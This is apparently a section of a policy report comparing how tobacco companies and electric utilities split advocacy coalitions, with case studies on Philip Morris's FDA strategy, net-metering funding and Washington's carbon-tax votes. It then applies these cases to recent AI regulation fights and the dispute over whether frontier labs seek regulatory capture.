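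Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saw this as a missed opportunity. The FDA did not get authority over tobacco for another 11 years. Pertschuk's book *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) defended Myers and concluded, in Publishers Weekly's words, that the "killing blows" had come from the movement's own leaders. Washington Monthly's reviewer, who had covered the negotiations as a reporter, agreed with Pertschuk and complained that the states had spent most of their settlement money on things like potholes.

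Glantz saw the outcome as an escape from a bad deal. He said the first individual settlements had recovered what the states were owed without giving away anyone else's right to sue. The immunity in the 1997 deal would have applied to smokers and their families, who were not at the hotel negotiations. In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review of Pertschuk's book, Shatenstein didn't doubt Myers's good intentions but objected that the book never faced up to Myers's decision to attend the first meeting without consulting his allies. Allies who felt betrayed would not follow Myers afterward, and two rival coalitions kept fighting each other.

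The votes don't support the harshest version of Pertschuk's charge. By June 1998 the major health groups had been united against immunity for four months. Their unity may even have helped kill the bill, because they rejected the one thing the companies wanted, and the companies then spent their money on defeating the bill. Myers's group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, offered another explanation in *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…*, which reported that senators who consistently voted against the bill had taken far more tobacco money than its supporters. Pertschuk's case is stronger for the summer of 1997, when the companies still wanted a deal and a united movement might have bargained for better terms.

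There is no evidence that the companies offered the trade to split the movement. It was divisive anyway, because every group wanted the health measures but only some could accept the immunity. The White House's 2026 offer on child safety and state AI laws was also divisive, whatever its purpose.

### Philip Morris asks for regulation

In 1996, the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, and the tobacco companies sued. In February 2000, weeks before the Supreme Court ruled in the companies' favor, Philip Morris announced that it was open to some regulation.

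In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone used about 3,000 internal documents to find out why the company sought regulation. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board in 2001 that regulation would help people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. Its executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that a Republican Congress would write a milder law than a Democratic one. In the company's polling, 50% of adults had an unfavorable view of it, compared with 35% of those who knew it supported FDA regulation.

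The company's pollsters also produced evidence that the public wanted a compromise. When they first asked voters to choose between two extremes, about 53% agreed that the industry needed no further regulation, and 41% agreed that the government should regulate it nearly out of existence. They then described a middle course, similar to what Philip Morris wanted, and 70% found it acceptable. Lobbyists used polls like this one to persuade Democrats that limited regulation was the sensible position.

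The company hid some of its lobbying. In June 2001 Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company did not back a bill by Representative Tom Davis of Virginia. But its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points for Davis and a draft letter asking colleagues to co-sponsor the bill.

Myers did not trust Philip Morris's change of position, and in April 2001 he called its plan "a cynical proposal" that would lead to business as usual (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Opposes Philip Morris' Cynical FDA Proposal* (2001)). When talks over a bill broke down in October 2003, the company blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA have the power to ban cigarettes. Myers called that completely false and said the real obstacle was the loopholes the industry wanted (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed* (2003)). The company's explanation used the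 prohibition frame from its 1996 plan.

The two sides nevertheless agreed on terms, and by 2004 they supported the same bill. It passed the Senate that year but not the House, and a version became law in June 2009. The table compares what Philip Morris had asked for around 2001 with what it got.

| What Philip Morris wanted | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|
| No power to ban cigarettes or remove all nicotine | Granted |
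| No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing to adult smokers | Set no such limit |
| Small, text-only warnings | Required large graphic warnings |
| Continued use of "light" and "ultra light" | Banned the terms |
| Reduced-risk products judged by their benefit to individual smokers | Required a benefit to the whole population |

It also won an exemption for menthol when the law banned other flavors. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) notes that many people believed the exemption was granted in exchange for the company's support. More than three-quarters of African American smokers smoked menthols, and seven former health secretaries had urged Congress to ban menthol cigarettes.

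### Who gained from the 2009 law

Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill because they thought tight advertising limits would make it harder to take customers from the market leader. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Investor's Business Daily that this could happen, but thought the FDA's new powers were worth it. Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists fits this alliance well, except that Philip Morris also expected to gain respectability. The day after President Obama signed the law, presenting it as a victory over the industry, Philip Morris's home page advertised its support for federal regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009).

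Other health advocates opposed the law. In *Thank You for Regulating*, written before the law passed, Barker (2009) called an earlier version a case of regulatory capture, meaning that a company had shaped the rules to suit itself. He compared the company to the railroads of the 1880s, which accepted federal regulation once they saw it was coming and then worked to make it harmless. He also warned that the FDA, already short of staff and expertise, would struggle with the new work.

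Glantz was still arguing against compromise. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) praised much of the law, including its marketing limits and the states' new freedom to regulate cigarette advertising. But they objected that it blocked states from setting their own product standards and gave industry representatives non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

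Past events also supported their position. Congress required warning labels in 1965, but in exchange it barred state and local rules on cigarette advertising for 44 years. The 1970 ban on television cigarette commercials also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run. They saw Congress's decision to make airline flights smoke-free, despite the industry's opposition, as proof that a united movement could win without a deal. In their view, the health groups settled in 2009 for terms they had negotiated when Republicans ran Congress, even though the groups could probably have got more from Obama and a Democratic majority.

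The Campaign and its allies replied that the first federal law to regulate tobacco products was in force, 45 years after the surgeon general's report on smoking and lung cancer, and that no one could be sure a tougher bill would have passed.

Critics also connected the alliance to Project Sunrise. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* argues that the company followed its old plan closely by finding common ground with the Campaign on youth smoking. Philip Morris did call the joint effort a partnership, which dismayed the Campaign and other health groups. But the Campaign had wanted FDA regulation before Philip Morris did and had rejected the company's first proposal. It got most of the law it had wanted since the 1990s, including several provisions that the company had resisted. Philip Morris got the partnership that Slavitt had recommended,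 but the split did not stop the bill, so this time the company gained from a regulation that passed.

### "Harm reduction" against "prohibitionists"

E-cigarettes gave tobacco companies a better issue for dividing the movement than youth smoking. Supporters of harm reduction want smokers who can't quit to switch to a less dangerous source of nicotine. Their opponents worry that the new products will addict young people and make smoking look normal again. Both sides want to save lives, and the evidence in the 2010s was too limited to settle the dispute.

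In 2014 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, wrote a ten-year plan for its corporate affairs. Reuters later published a leaked copy. The planners noted divisions in the anti-tobacco movement and wanted to "amplify voices of 'harm reduction' supporters vs 'prohibitionists'", as The Conversation reported in 2018. The "prohibitionist" label was almost 20 years old when they wrote the plan.

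In 2017 the company promised $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Derek Yach, who had worked on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, led it. Tobacco control experts then argued over whether to deal with the foundation. Yach denied speaking for the industry, and the company said experts, governments and industry should address smoking together.

The company was paying to widen an existing disagreement. In 2014 public health experts had sent the head of the World Health Organization letters for and against regulating e-cigarettes, and nobody has shown that the company arranged either.

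Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019), in *E-Cigarettes*, measured how deep the disagreement was in Scotland, where the government consulted the public in 2014 and 2015 before passing a law on e-cigarettes. They recorded the positions of 90 health organizations on each proposal and mapped the links between the organizations' websites. They also interviewed 18 people from the health sector after the law passed.

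Interviewees described bitter conflict within the movement. One said that e-cigarettes had "absolutely divided the community which was so united", and others spoke of tribal behavior and broken friendships. The organizations' written responses showed much less division.

| Proposal | Supported | No clear position | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sales to people under 18 | 84 (93%) | 5 | 1 |
| Restrict advertising | 76 (84%) | 10 | 4 |
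| Ban vaping in public places | 54 (60%) | 25 | 11 |

Even on the most divisive proposal, supporters outnumbered opponents by about five to one. Weishaar and colleagues concluded that the groups may have missed a chance to campaign together on age limits and advertising. One public health professional could not remember anyone trying to write a joint statement.

The count of organizations probably makes the movement look more united than it was, because it gives a local health body the same weight as a leading campaign group. Of the 90 organizations, 62 took part only once. The dissenters included some of the most influential groups. The English branch of Action on Smoking and Health was one of the four that did not support restrictions on advertising, and none of the charity's branches in Scotland, England and Wales backed a ban on vaping in public. Also, the interviews took place in 2016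 and 2017, after two more years of argument.

Interviewees blamed the quarrel on a lack of good evidence, reporters who wanted a fight, a few prominent people with strong opinions, and deep differences over whether to trust a product that tobacco companies sold. Weishaar and colleagues mention Project Sunrise as background, but they did not look for company influence on the Scottish groups and found no sponsor behind the quarrel.

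The 2016 act passed despite the quarrel, setting a minimum age of 18 and restricting advertising, the two proposals with the most support. According to the people interviewed, the argument over e-cigarettes diverted meetings, attention and millions of pounds in research money from tobacco taxes, media campaigns and services that help smokers quit.

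## Energy: a split that utilities paid for and a split that arose by itself

American electric utilities have paid for an argument that sets civil rights groups and advocates for the poor against environmentalists. The evidence comes from leaked documents, tax records and the utilities' own reports of their charitable gifts, not from court-ordered disclosure as with Philip Morris's Project Sunrise. In Washington State, similar groups divided over a carbon tax in 2016, but there is no sign that a company paid any of them to. Voters there later decided on two more climate measures, so we can roughly estimate how much the split hurt the carbon tax.

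### Net metering and the "cost shift"

A policy called net metering has made solar panels worth buying for many American households. When the panels produce more power than the household uses, the surplus goes to the grid and the utility credits it to the household's bill, traditionally at the full retail price.

That price covers the wires, the poles and the people who repair them, as well as the electricity. A household whose credits cancel its bill still draws power from the grid at night but pays little toward the grid's upkeep. The utility can make up the difference by raising rates, and households without panels then pay most of the increase. Utilities call this the cost shift, and because people with panels tend to be richer, they also describe it as the poor subsidizing the rich.

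The size of the shift depends on how many households have panels and on how much money their power saves the utility. Suppose a utility has 100,000 households that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so each pays $2,000 a year. Some households install panels that produce as much power as the household uses, and their bills fall to zero. The table shows how the yearly bill changes for each household without panels.

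| Households with panels | Solar power saves the utility 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | It saves 16 cents | It saves 24 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$12 | +$4 | −$4 |
| 5% | +$63 | +$21 | −$21 |
| 10% | +$133 | +$44 | −$44 |

Solar power can save a utility more than the retail price if it arrives when demand peaks, because the utility can then put off building lines and power plants. In that case the households with panels subsidize everyone else.

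### The money behind the argument

Floodlight's *‘What corruption gets you’*, a joint investigation with the news site Capital B, describes a leaked 2014 conference call of the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. On the call, an employee of the consulting firm NetCommunications promised a report from a group called the Energy Equity Alliance, which apparently didn't legally exist yet. The group was formed in Florida a month later, with former state legislator Joe Gibbons as its director. The institute paid NetCommunications $750,000 for consulting in 2015.

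That year Gibbons visited the Rev. Nelson Johnson, a civil rights veteran in North Carolina whose church was fighting for the right to buy power from panels on its own roof. Gibbons told him that rooftop solar was bad for people of color. Johnson turned him down. "It felt like he was an employee of Duke," he said, referring to the state's largest power company. Gibbons denied taking money from any utility. Little is public about his group's finances, so the documented link to utilities is through the consultants who set up the group, not through a payment to it.

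Other groups did take the utilities' money. The Edison Electric Institute gave to several organizations of Black legislators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minority groups back energy companies in fight against solar power*. Two of them then backed model legislation to limit the appeal of net metering. Gibbons had persuaded one of the two, the National Black Caucus of State Legislators, to pass a resolution that closely resembled a draft from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that utilities help fund.

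| Who paid | Who received it | How much | What the recipients did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison Electric Institute | NetCommunications | $750,000 in 2015 | Helped to launch the Energy Equity Alliance |
| Edison Electric Institute | Organizations of Black legislators | $147,500 from 2008 to 2013 | Two of them backed limits on net metering |
| Groups run by Matrix, a consulting firm for power companies | Charles Steele Jr. of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King Jr. founded | $115,000 | Opposed the expansion of rooftop solar in Arizona |
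| California's electric utilities | 71 members of a coalition against the state's net metering rules | $1.67 million in 2020 | Lent their names to the campaign |

Steele confirmed one payment and called it a contribution to civil rights work. Matrix's founder said the suggestion that his firm deployed such groups was "untrue and offensive". Some of the money Floodlight traced was unrelated to solar power. Matrix also paid about $170,000 to an official of another civil rights organization, who was building support for a power company's takeover of a city utility in Florida.

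The California money went to members of Affordable Clean Energy for All, a coalition of community, faith and business groups that announced itself in February 2021. A year later it was running television advertisements that showed a mansion with solar panels, then worried consumers. An article by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, compared the coalition's membership list with the utilities' reports of their charitable giving in 2020. It found that 71 members had received money, about $23,500 each on average, and 53 had received none. The coalition openly listed the three big utilities as members, though its first press release didn't mention them.

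These figures show who paid, but they are weaker evidence that the payments changed anyone's mind. The 2020 gifts came before the coalition's launch, and utilities give to many kinds of charities. Southern California Edison had also funded three groups on the solar side, according to the coalition's spokesperson. The Rev. Frank Jackson Jr., whose foundation had recently received $50,000 from that company, said the gift played no part in his decision to join and that he wanted to relieve poor and elderly people of rising bills. The director of a Hispanic chamber of commerce said he signed up because the coalition's emails described a worthy cause. A fair test would compare the groups that took money with similar groups that didn't, but the published reports don't do this.

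The resentment existed before the utilities' money arrived. The Los Angeles Times reported a long-standing perception in many minority communities that environmental causes belong to the affluent. Jacqui Patterson directed environmental justice work for the NAACP, the largest civil rights organization. She supported solar incentives but said she didn't blame people "who are afraid that the deck is stacked against them". The national NAACP and its Indiana branch backed solar incentives, while the Florida branch, which has utilities among its donors, urged officials to end a major one. In 2020 the national NAACP asked its branches to stop taking power companies' money.

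### How far the cost shift is real

The most thorough review is the National Academies' *The Role of Net Metering in the Evolving Electricity System* (2023). Its committee concluded that costs can shift to other customers when the utility credits solar power at the retail price, that price exceeds what the power is worth, and what solar households still pay doesn't cover the cost of serving them. The customers who bear those costs are disproportionately poor, because households with panels are more likely to be affluent, well educated and White.

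The committee also described the opposite case, in which few people have panels, rates are low and the sun shines at the hours of highest demand. It thought cleaner air and a more resilient grid might offset any shift, or more than offset it. But it found the evidence "not sufficient to draw definitive conclusions" and said the answer depends on location.

In 2015, when net metering was under attack in Indiana and other states, Indiana had about 600 net metering customers. Even if each had shifted $1,000 a year onto others, the cost would have been about 20 cents a year for each of the state's roughly three million electricity customers. In California, by contrast, an independent consumer advocate within the state's utility commission estimated that solar policies shifted billions of dollars in costs onto other customers. The solar industry and some environmental groups thought the estimate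 was too high. But the Natural Resources Defense Council, a leading national environmental group, and The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group that often opposes the utilities, agreed that a harmful shift was taking place.

The utilities' argument was weak in most of the states where Gibbons first made it and fairly strong in California. A spokesman for the Edison Electric Institute defended its campaign by citing the National Academies' finding that rates stay fairly stable while few people have panels and may rise as more install them. Only about 1% of customers had panels nationwide, and the share was below 5% in all but four states. The finding supports a warning about the future, but not the claim that poor families in North Carolina were already subsidizing rich ones in 2015.

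In December 2021, California's utility commission proposed cutting the credits and charging solar households the highest monthly fee in the country. A year later, after a backlash, it dropped the fee but still cut the credits sharply for new customers. Its decision also recommended spending about $600 million in state money on solar panels and batteries in disadvantaged communities, which answered part of the equity argument in a way that utilities had not asked for. Under the old rules, low-income solar owners on discounted rates got credits 30% to 35% smaller for the same power.

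For net metering, the question about sponsorship has a clear answer. It is harder to find a group that withdrew its support, since nothing in the record shows that the California coalition's members favored net metering before they opposed it. Nine environmental justice groups refused to join either side and wrote that their voices "will not be co-opted by external parties".

### Washington's tax swap

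A carbon tax makes fossil fuels more expensive so that people and companies burn less of them. The government then has to decide what to do with the money. Initiative 732, on Washington State's ballot in November 2016, would have given it all back by cutting other taxes.

The tax would have started at $15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide in 2017, risen to $25 the next year and then climbed slowly to $100. At $25 a ton, it would have added about 25 cents to a gallon of gasoline. In return, the state sales tax would have fallen from 6.5% to 5.5%, manufacturers would have paid almost no business tax, and about 460,000 low-income households would have received rebates of up to $1,500 a year. A family that bought 500 gallons of gasoline and $20,000 of taxable goods would have paid $125 more for the gasoline and $200 less in sales tax.

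Yoram Bauman, an economist, designed the swap with his small group, Carbon Washington. He hoped that moderate Republicans would accept a carbon tax if it didn't make the government bigger. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a larger coalition that included environmental groups, unions and organizations from communities of color, was already working on its own plan. The Alliance wanted to spend the money on clean energy and on the places that pollution had hurt most.

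*Who Joined the Pigou Club?* (Anderson 2017), a preliminary study of the vote, describes how the two sides nearly agreed. In late 2015 Carbon Washington surprised the Alliance by collecting more than 350,000 signatures, enough to put its measure on the ballot. The Alliance asked it to throw the signatures away and write a new plan together. Carbon Washington voted to accept, but after weeks without progress it changed its mind and submitted the signatures. The Alliance then dropped its own plans for 2016, because two rival carbon measures would probably both have lost.

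Front and Centered, a coalition of social justice groups, the State Labor Council and the state Democratic Party all opposed I-732. The Sierra Club adopted a position it called "Do Not Support", and some of its local members quit over this. Among the major environmental groups, only Audubon campaigned for the measure. The groups that held back had several reasons:

- State budget officials estimated that the swap would lose $797 million over six years, as the Tax Policy Center reported. A court had already held the state in contempt for underfunding its schools, and state employees had gone without a raise since 2008. Governor Jay Inslee, a prominent advocate of climate action, opposed the measure because of the budget.
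- They wanted the money for green jobs, public transit and clean energy.
- They believed that voters would like a spending plan better.
- Communities of color had no part in writing it. The Sierra Club said they should have been at the center of the discussion.

The first objection was open to dispute. The Sightline Institute, a Seattle think tank, thought the loss would be much smaller, and Carbon Washington expected a gain. The claim that the swap was unfair to the poor was even weaker, because sales taxes take a larger share of poor families' income than of rich ones', and the Tax Policy Center's writer pointed out that Washington had the most regressive tax system in the country. But Sightline also estimated that about 340,000 low-income families would get no rebate, and state law would have barred the legislature from fixing this for two years.

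Bauman called the plan "business-friendly" to attract conservatives, which gave progressives another reason to distrust it. KC Golden of the nonprofit Climate Solutions said that the promise to unions and communities of color sounded "a lot like 'trickle-down' economics". Charles Komanoff of the Carbon Tax Center, who admired the plan, thought its supporters should have presented it as help for low- and middle-income families. The Nation's *The Carbon Tax on the Ballot in Washington State* objected that big polluters such as ExxonMobil favored this kind of tax. As in Andreessen's essay on AI, the rule's supporters became a reason to reject it.

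Industry also opposed I-732, but late and with little money. Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation’s First Carbon Tax* names as opponents a fuel refiners' association, Koch Industries, Kaiser Aluminum, steel, cement and paper companies, and the electric utility with the state's highest carbon emissions. Opponents raised $1.4 million, less than half of what supporters spent, and about 70% of it came from refiners and energy-intensive companies in the last two weeks of the campaign. This money cannot have caused the split among environmentalists, which Grist reported had become public the year before.

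### Did the split decide the vote?

I-732 lost, with 40.75% in favor. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor compared the results in 6,038 of the state's precincts in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019). They measured each precinct's ideology from its votes on 12 other ballot questions, such as gun control and the minimum wage. Ideology explained 91% of the differences between precincts in support for a carbon tax. Whether the local state legislator had endorsed I-732 explained none of the remaining differences.

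The study could not have detected an effect from the quarrel among progressive leaders. Only 24 of 147 legislators took a public position, and all of them supported the measure, so the comparison includes no opponents. The state party and the Sierra Club also opposed the measure or declined to back it, but they did so statewide. If that had lowered support for I-732 by five points in every precinct, ideology would have explained the differences between precincts just as well. Anderson's earlier draft described the role of party and environmental leaders as "less clear".

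The draft also argued that ordinary Democrats did not follow their leaders. Its estimates imply that 68% of people who voted for the Democratic or Green presidential candidate supported I-732, compared with about 5.5% of everyone else. Precincts with many people of color did not vote disproportionately against it, although groups speaking for those communities had led the opposition.

Some evidence points the other way. In an October poll, 61% of Democrats supported I-732, 9% opposed it and 30% were undecided. If 68% voted for it, about three-quarters of the undecided Democrats must have voted no. Some may have heard that their party opposed it. Others may have been put off by the ballot text, which began by saying that the measure "concerns taxes" and never mentioned climate change. In another poll that month, 63% of Democrats supported the measure when given the ballot text, while 78% supported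 new limits or taxes on carbon "to fight climate change".

By the same estimates, Democratic and Green voters made up about 57% of the electorate. If nobody else had changed their vote, 84% of these voters would have had to support I-732 for it to reach 50%. That is well above 68%, and also above the 78% of Democrats who liked the idea when the pollster tied it to climate change. The estimates are rough because precinct totals don't show how individuals voted.

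Anderson and colleagues also used the Washington results to forecast the vote in other states, based on each state's presidential vote and population. They predicted that I-732 would have failed in every state, coming closest in Hawaii with 47.3%. The forecast assumes that every state would have had the same campaign as Washington, including the same quarrel on the left, so it can't show how a united campaign would have done.

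### The sequel

Two years later the Alliance put its own plan on the ballot. Initiative 1631 charged large emitters a "fee" that started at $15 a ton and spent the money on clean energy, water, forests and communities. This time the left was mostly united. Unions, tribes, social justice groups, Inslee and even Carbon Washington supported the initiative.

| | I-732 (2016) | I-1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
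| Use of the money | Tax cuts and rebates | 70% clean air and energy, 25% water and forests, 5% communities |
| Progressive groups | Divided | Mostly united |
| Spent in favor | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spent against | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Largest opposing donor | Kaiser Aluminum, $450,000 | BP, $13.15 million |
| Yes vote | 40.75% | 43.44% |

I-1631's vote share was only 2.7 points higher than I-732's. In the most liberal tenth of the electorate it was 12.5 points higher, which may be the clearest sign of how much support the quarrel had taken from I-732. Gains elsewhere were small, and conservative precincts moved slightly against I-1631. Anderson and colleagues calculated that even a 12.5-point gain in every left-leaning precinct would have brought the measure to only 47.6%.

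The comparison is unfair to I-1631, however, because the opposition spent more than 20 times as much as it had in 2016. BP, Phillips 66 and the refiner Andeavor supplied over four-fifths of the money. Research on California ballot measures suggests that being outspent two to one can lower a measure's vote by around ten points. A united left might therefore have gained much more against an opposition that spent as little as in 2016, but no Washington vote has tested this. The unity and the oil money were probably connected, though. Carbon Washington's plan had cut manufacturers' taxes partly to limit industry opposition, and a plan that offered industry nothing was likely to provoke it.

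The campaign also showed that polls can be a poor guide to how people will vote. Anderson and colleagues asked people across the country how they would vote on a measure like I-1631, and 67% said yes. Support among Washington residents was about 20 points lower than among similar people elsewhere, though there was no such gap on 11 other environmental questions. The researchers attribute the difference to the campaigns Washington residents had seen. Large majorities want AI regulated, but most of those voters have not seen a campaign against a particular AI bill, so some of their support may also disappear once they do.

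After I-1631 failed, supporters of a carbon price turned to the legislature, which had declined to pass a carbon tax in early 2018 (Rampell, *Washington state may yet lead on a carbon tax*). In May 2021 Inslee signed the Climate Commitment Act, which took effect in 2023. It sets a falling limit on the state's emissions and makes businesses that emit more than 25,000 metric tons a year buy permits. The state spends the proceeds on climate projects, much as the Alliance had wanted. The left was divided over the act, which Front and Centered opposed. BP, the biggest donor against I-1631, supported it.

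In 2024 opponents of Washington's climate law forced a public vote on repealing it. The hedge-fund manager Brian Heywood financed the measure, according to Hu's *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law*. Voters rejected repeal by about 62% to 38%, and Cornfield reported that the early count showed majorities against it in nearly two dozen of the state's 39 counties. Bloomberg's *Washington State Votes to Keep Carbon Tax That Was Up for Repeal* (2024) called the result a landmark win for local climate advocates.

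The state's voters rejected a carbon price in 2016 and 2018, then voted to keep one in 2024. Opinion may have changed, and by 2024 the program had raised billions of dollars for projects that people could see. But part of the shift has a simpler explanation. The majority voted no all three times, and studies of ballot measures find that uncertain voters tend to prefer the status quo, which by 2024 included a carbon price.

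The 2016 quarrel therefore probably did not keep Washington from getting a carbon tax. A united left lost in 2018 with a measure it had written itself, and the legislature passed the law that survived while some of the same groups were still on opposite sides. The quarrel may have delayed the Alliance's measure by two years, because the Alliance gave up its place on the 2016 ballot, but the oil companies could just as easily have spent their $26 million against the measure that year.

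## Who gained from each split

Oil refiners opposed Washington's 2016 carbon tax and voters rejected it, but the tax would probably have failed even if the left had not quarreled over it. In the fights over AI, it is also much easier to list who got what they asked for than to show that a framing was the reason.

### Four fights compared

The table covers four AI fights that ended in a definite decision. Meta and Mistral count as open-weight developers because they published the weights of their best-known models at the time.

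| Fight | Frame used | Open-weight developers | Closed labs | Investors | Advocacy groups | Outcome | Who got the outcome they had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Open versus closed | Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI objected | Google and OpenAI against; Anthropic for, after amendments | Andreessen Horowitz against | Three groups sponsored it | Governor Newsom vetoed it | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
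| SB 53, 2025 | Innovation versus caution | Meta spoke well of it after the signing | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance | Andreessen Horowitz objected in part | Encode and others for | Newsom signed it, without audits or a duty of care | Anthropic; advocacy groups in part |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Innovation versus a patchwork of laws | Meta for | Microsoft for; Anthropic against | Andreessen Horowitz for | More than 130 organizations against | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Advocacy groups, the states, Anthropic |
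| EU general-purpose rules, 2023 | Innovation versus caution | Mistral against strict rules | OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act | Mistral's shareholder Cédric O against strict rules | Groups in both the ethics and safety camps for | Binding rules, with some exemptions for open models | Mistral in part; advocacy groups in part |

The companies that wanted fewer rules won outright only on SB 1047. Anthropic has the best record of any company in the table, since it backed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, which it called "too blunt" according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). But the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, would have done so without Anthropic's opposition, because Republican governors, unions and songwriters also opposed it.

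A fight like this has two main outcomes and organized groups on both sides, so some group always gets what it asked for, whatever arguments anyone used. Groups also change what they ask for. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final SB 53 went only a little way toward this, but OpenAI praised it. Whether OpenAI counts as a winner therefore depends on whether the table uses its position in August or its position after the bill was final.

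OpenAI argued in 2024 that national security risks were a federal matter, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own bill, as Kohler reported. OpenAI got one part of its request, the veto, but neither it nor Wiener got the federal law.

Crediting a frame with an outcome requires evidence that people with deciding votes supported the measure, heard the frame and then changed sides. Of the four fights, only the 2023 one in Europe comes close to meeting this standard.

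### The charge that regulation is the wedge

Andreessen and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, think this account misidentifies the winners. They see alarm about AI as itself a wedge that separates people who distrust big companies from the startups and open-source developers who could compete with those companies. In their view, the leading labs gain from the resulting rules.

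Andreessen's main evidence in his 2023 essay was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks then grew much larger. However, some of the largest mergers, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Washington Mutual and Wells Fargo's of Wachovia, began in 2008, before the law existed, which weakens the example.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for the spread of state AI laws, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Sacks had his own interests in the matter, and Axios noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy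 Silicon Valley tech circles.

The argument became more specific on November 30, 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier models. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't suit the many small custom models that businesses use.

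An outside audit is a fixed cost, but some parts of Amodei's plan are not. The table sorts the plan's five principles by the kind of burden each would probably impose.

| Principle | Main cost | Who would feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Staff time, mostly fixed | The smallest developers the law covers |
| Testing and auditing | Fees and staff time, mostly fixed | The smallest developers the law covers |
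| Evaluators inside the labs | Staff time, and outsiders seeing trade secrets | Small developers for the staff time, leading ones for the secrets |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Lost time | Labs whose newest models speed up research the most |
| Government control over pace, including power to block training or release | Delay | Labs with the strongest models |

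Sacks's objection fits the first two rows well but the last two badly. A startup with an ordinary model loses little by waiting 90 days to use it for research, while a lab whose newest model writes most of its code could lose much of its lead. A company trying to lock in its advantage would be unlikely to choose those rules unless it expected them to be weakened or thought its rivals would be hit harder.

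As proof of good faith, Anthropic pointed to the waiting period it had adopted and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. But the waiting period is only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. That could mean investors expected the plan to help the company, but one morning's price for a newly listed, volatile stock is weak evidence.

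Sacks had already told the labs to slow down by themselves if they were worried. According to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he preferred product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, to a system of government approval. Amodei answers that a lab that slows down alone falls behind, so "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Amodei also wants to keep liability, and wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company looking for shelter in regulation would normally want that protection.

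Fortune's *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei Wants a DMV for AI* (2026) made a different reply to Sacks, which was that many industries thrive under safety regulation. This is true but misses his point. An industry can thrive with very few companies in it, and large passenger jets, nearly all of which come from Boeing or Airbus, are an example. (The cost of developing a jet probably explains that better than safety rules do.)

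### What the labs did when there was a bill

The leading labs mostly did not support regulation in the four fights above, although Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had the most money to spend on compliance and the most to gain from keeping startups out. This is evidence against the claim that regulation mainly benefits leading labs.

Anthropic, the exception, fits the theory better. It was well placed to comply with SB 1047, and its customers cared about safety. Philip Morris similarly supported a 2009 law that its rivals opposed. But SB 1047 would also have made Anthropic pay for annual audits.

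The theory fits 2026 better than 2024. By July, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all discussing some form of certification, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that they already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it. On the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed people. Since then the labs have asked for more than they did in any of the four fights in the table, but they have done so in essays, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new federal laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. A company risks little by calling for regulation in general until it has to respond to a particular text.

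### What thresholds can and can't do

Legislators usually answer the capture argument by exempting small companies. SB 53, for example, spares companies with revenue of $500 million or less its heaviest duties. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.02% for one with revenue of $50 billion. So medium-sized labs trying to catch up with the leaders have the most reason to complain, but these labs are rarer than startups and attract less sympathy.

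*Ninety-five theses on AI* also argues that testing and disclosure rules for training runs above $100 million aren't regulatory capture, since compliance costs little compared with the computing. That seems right at $100 million, but the argument gets weaker as the threshold falls.
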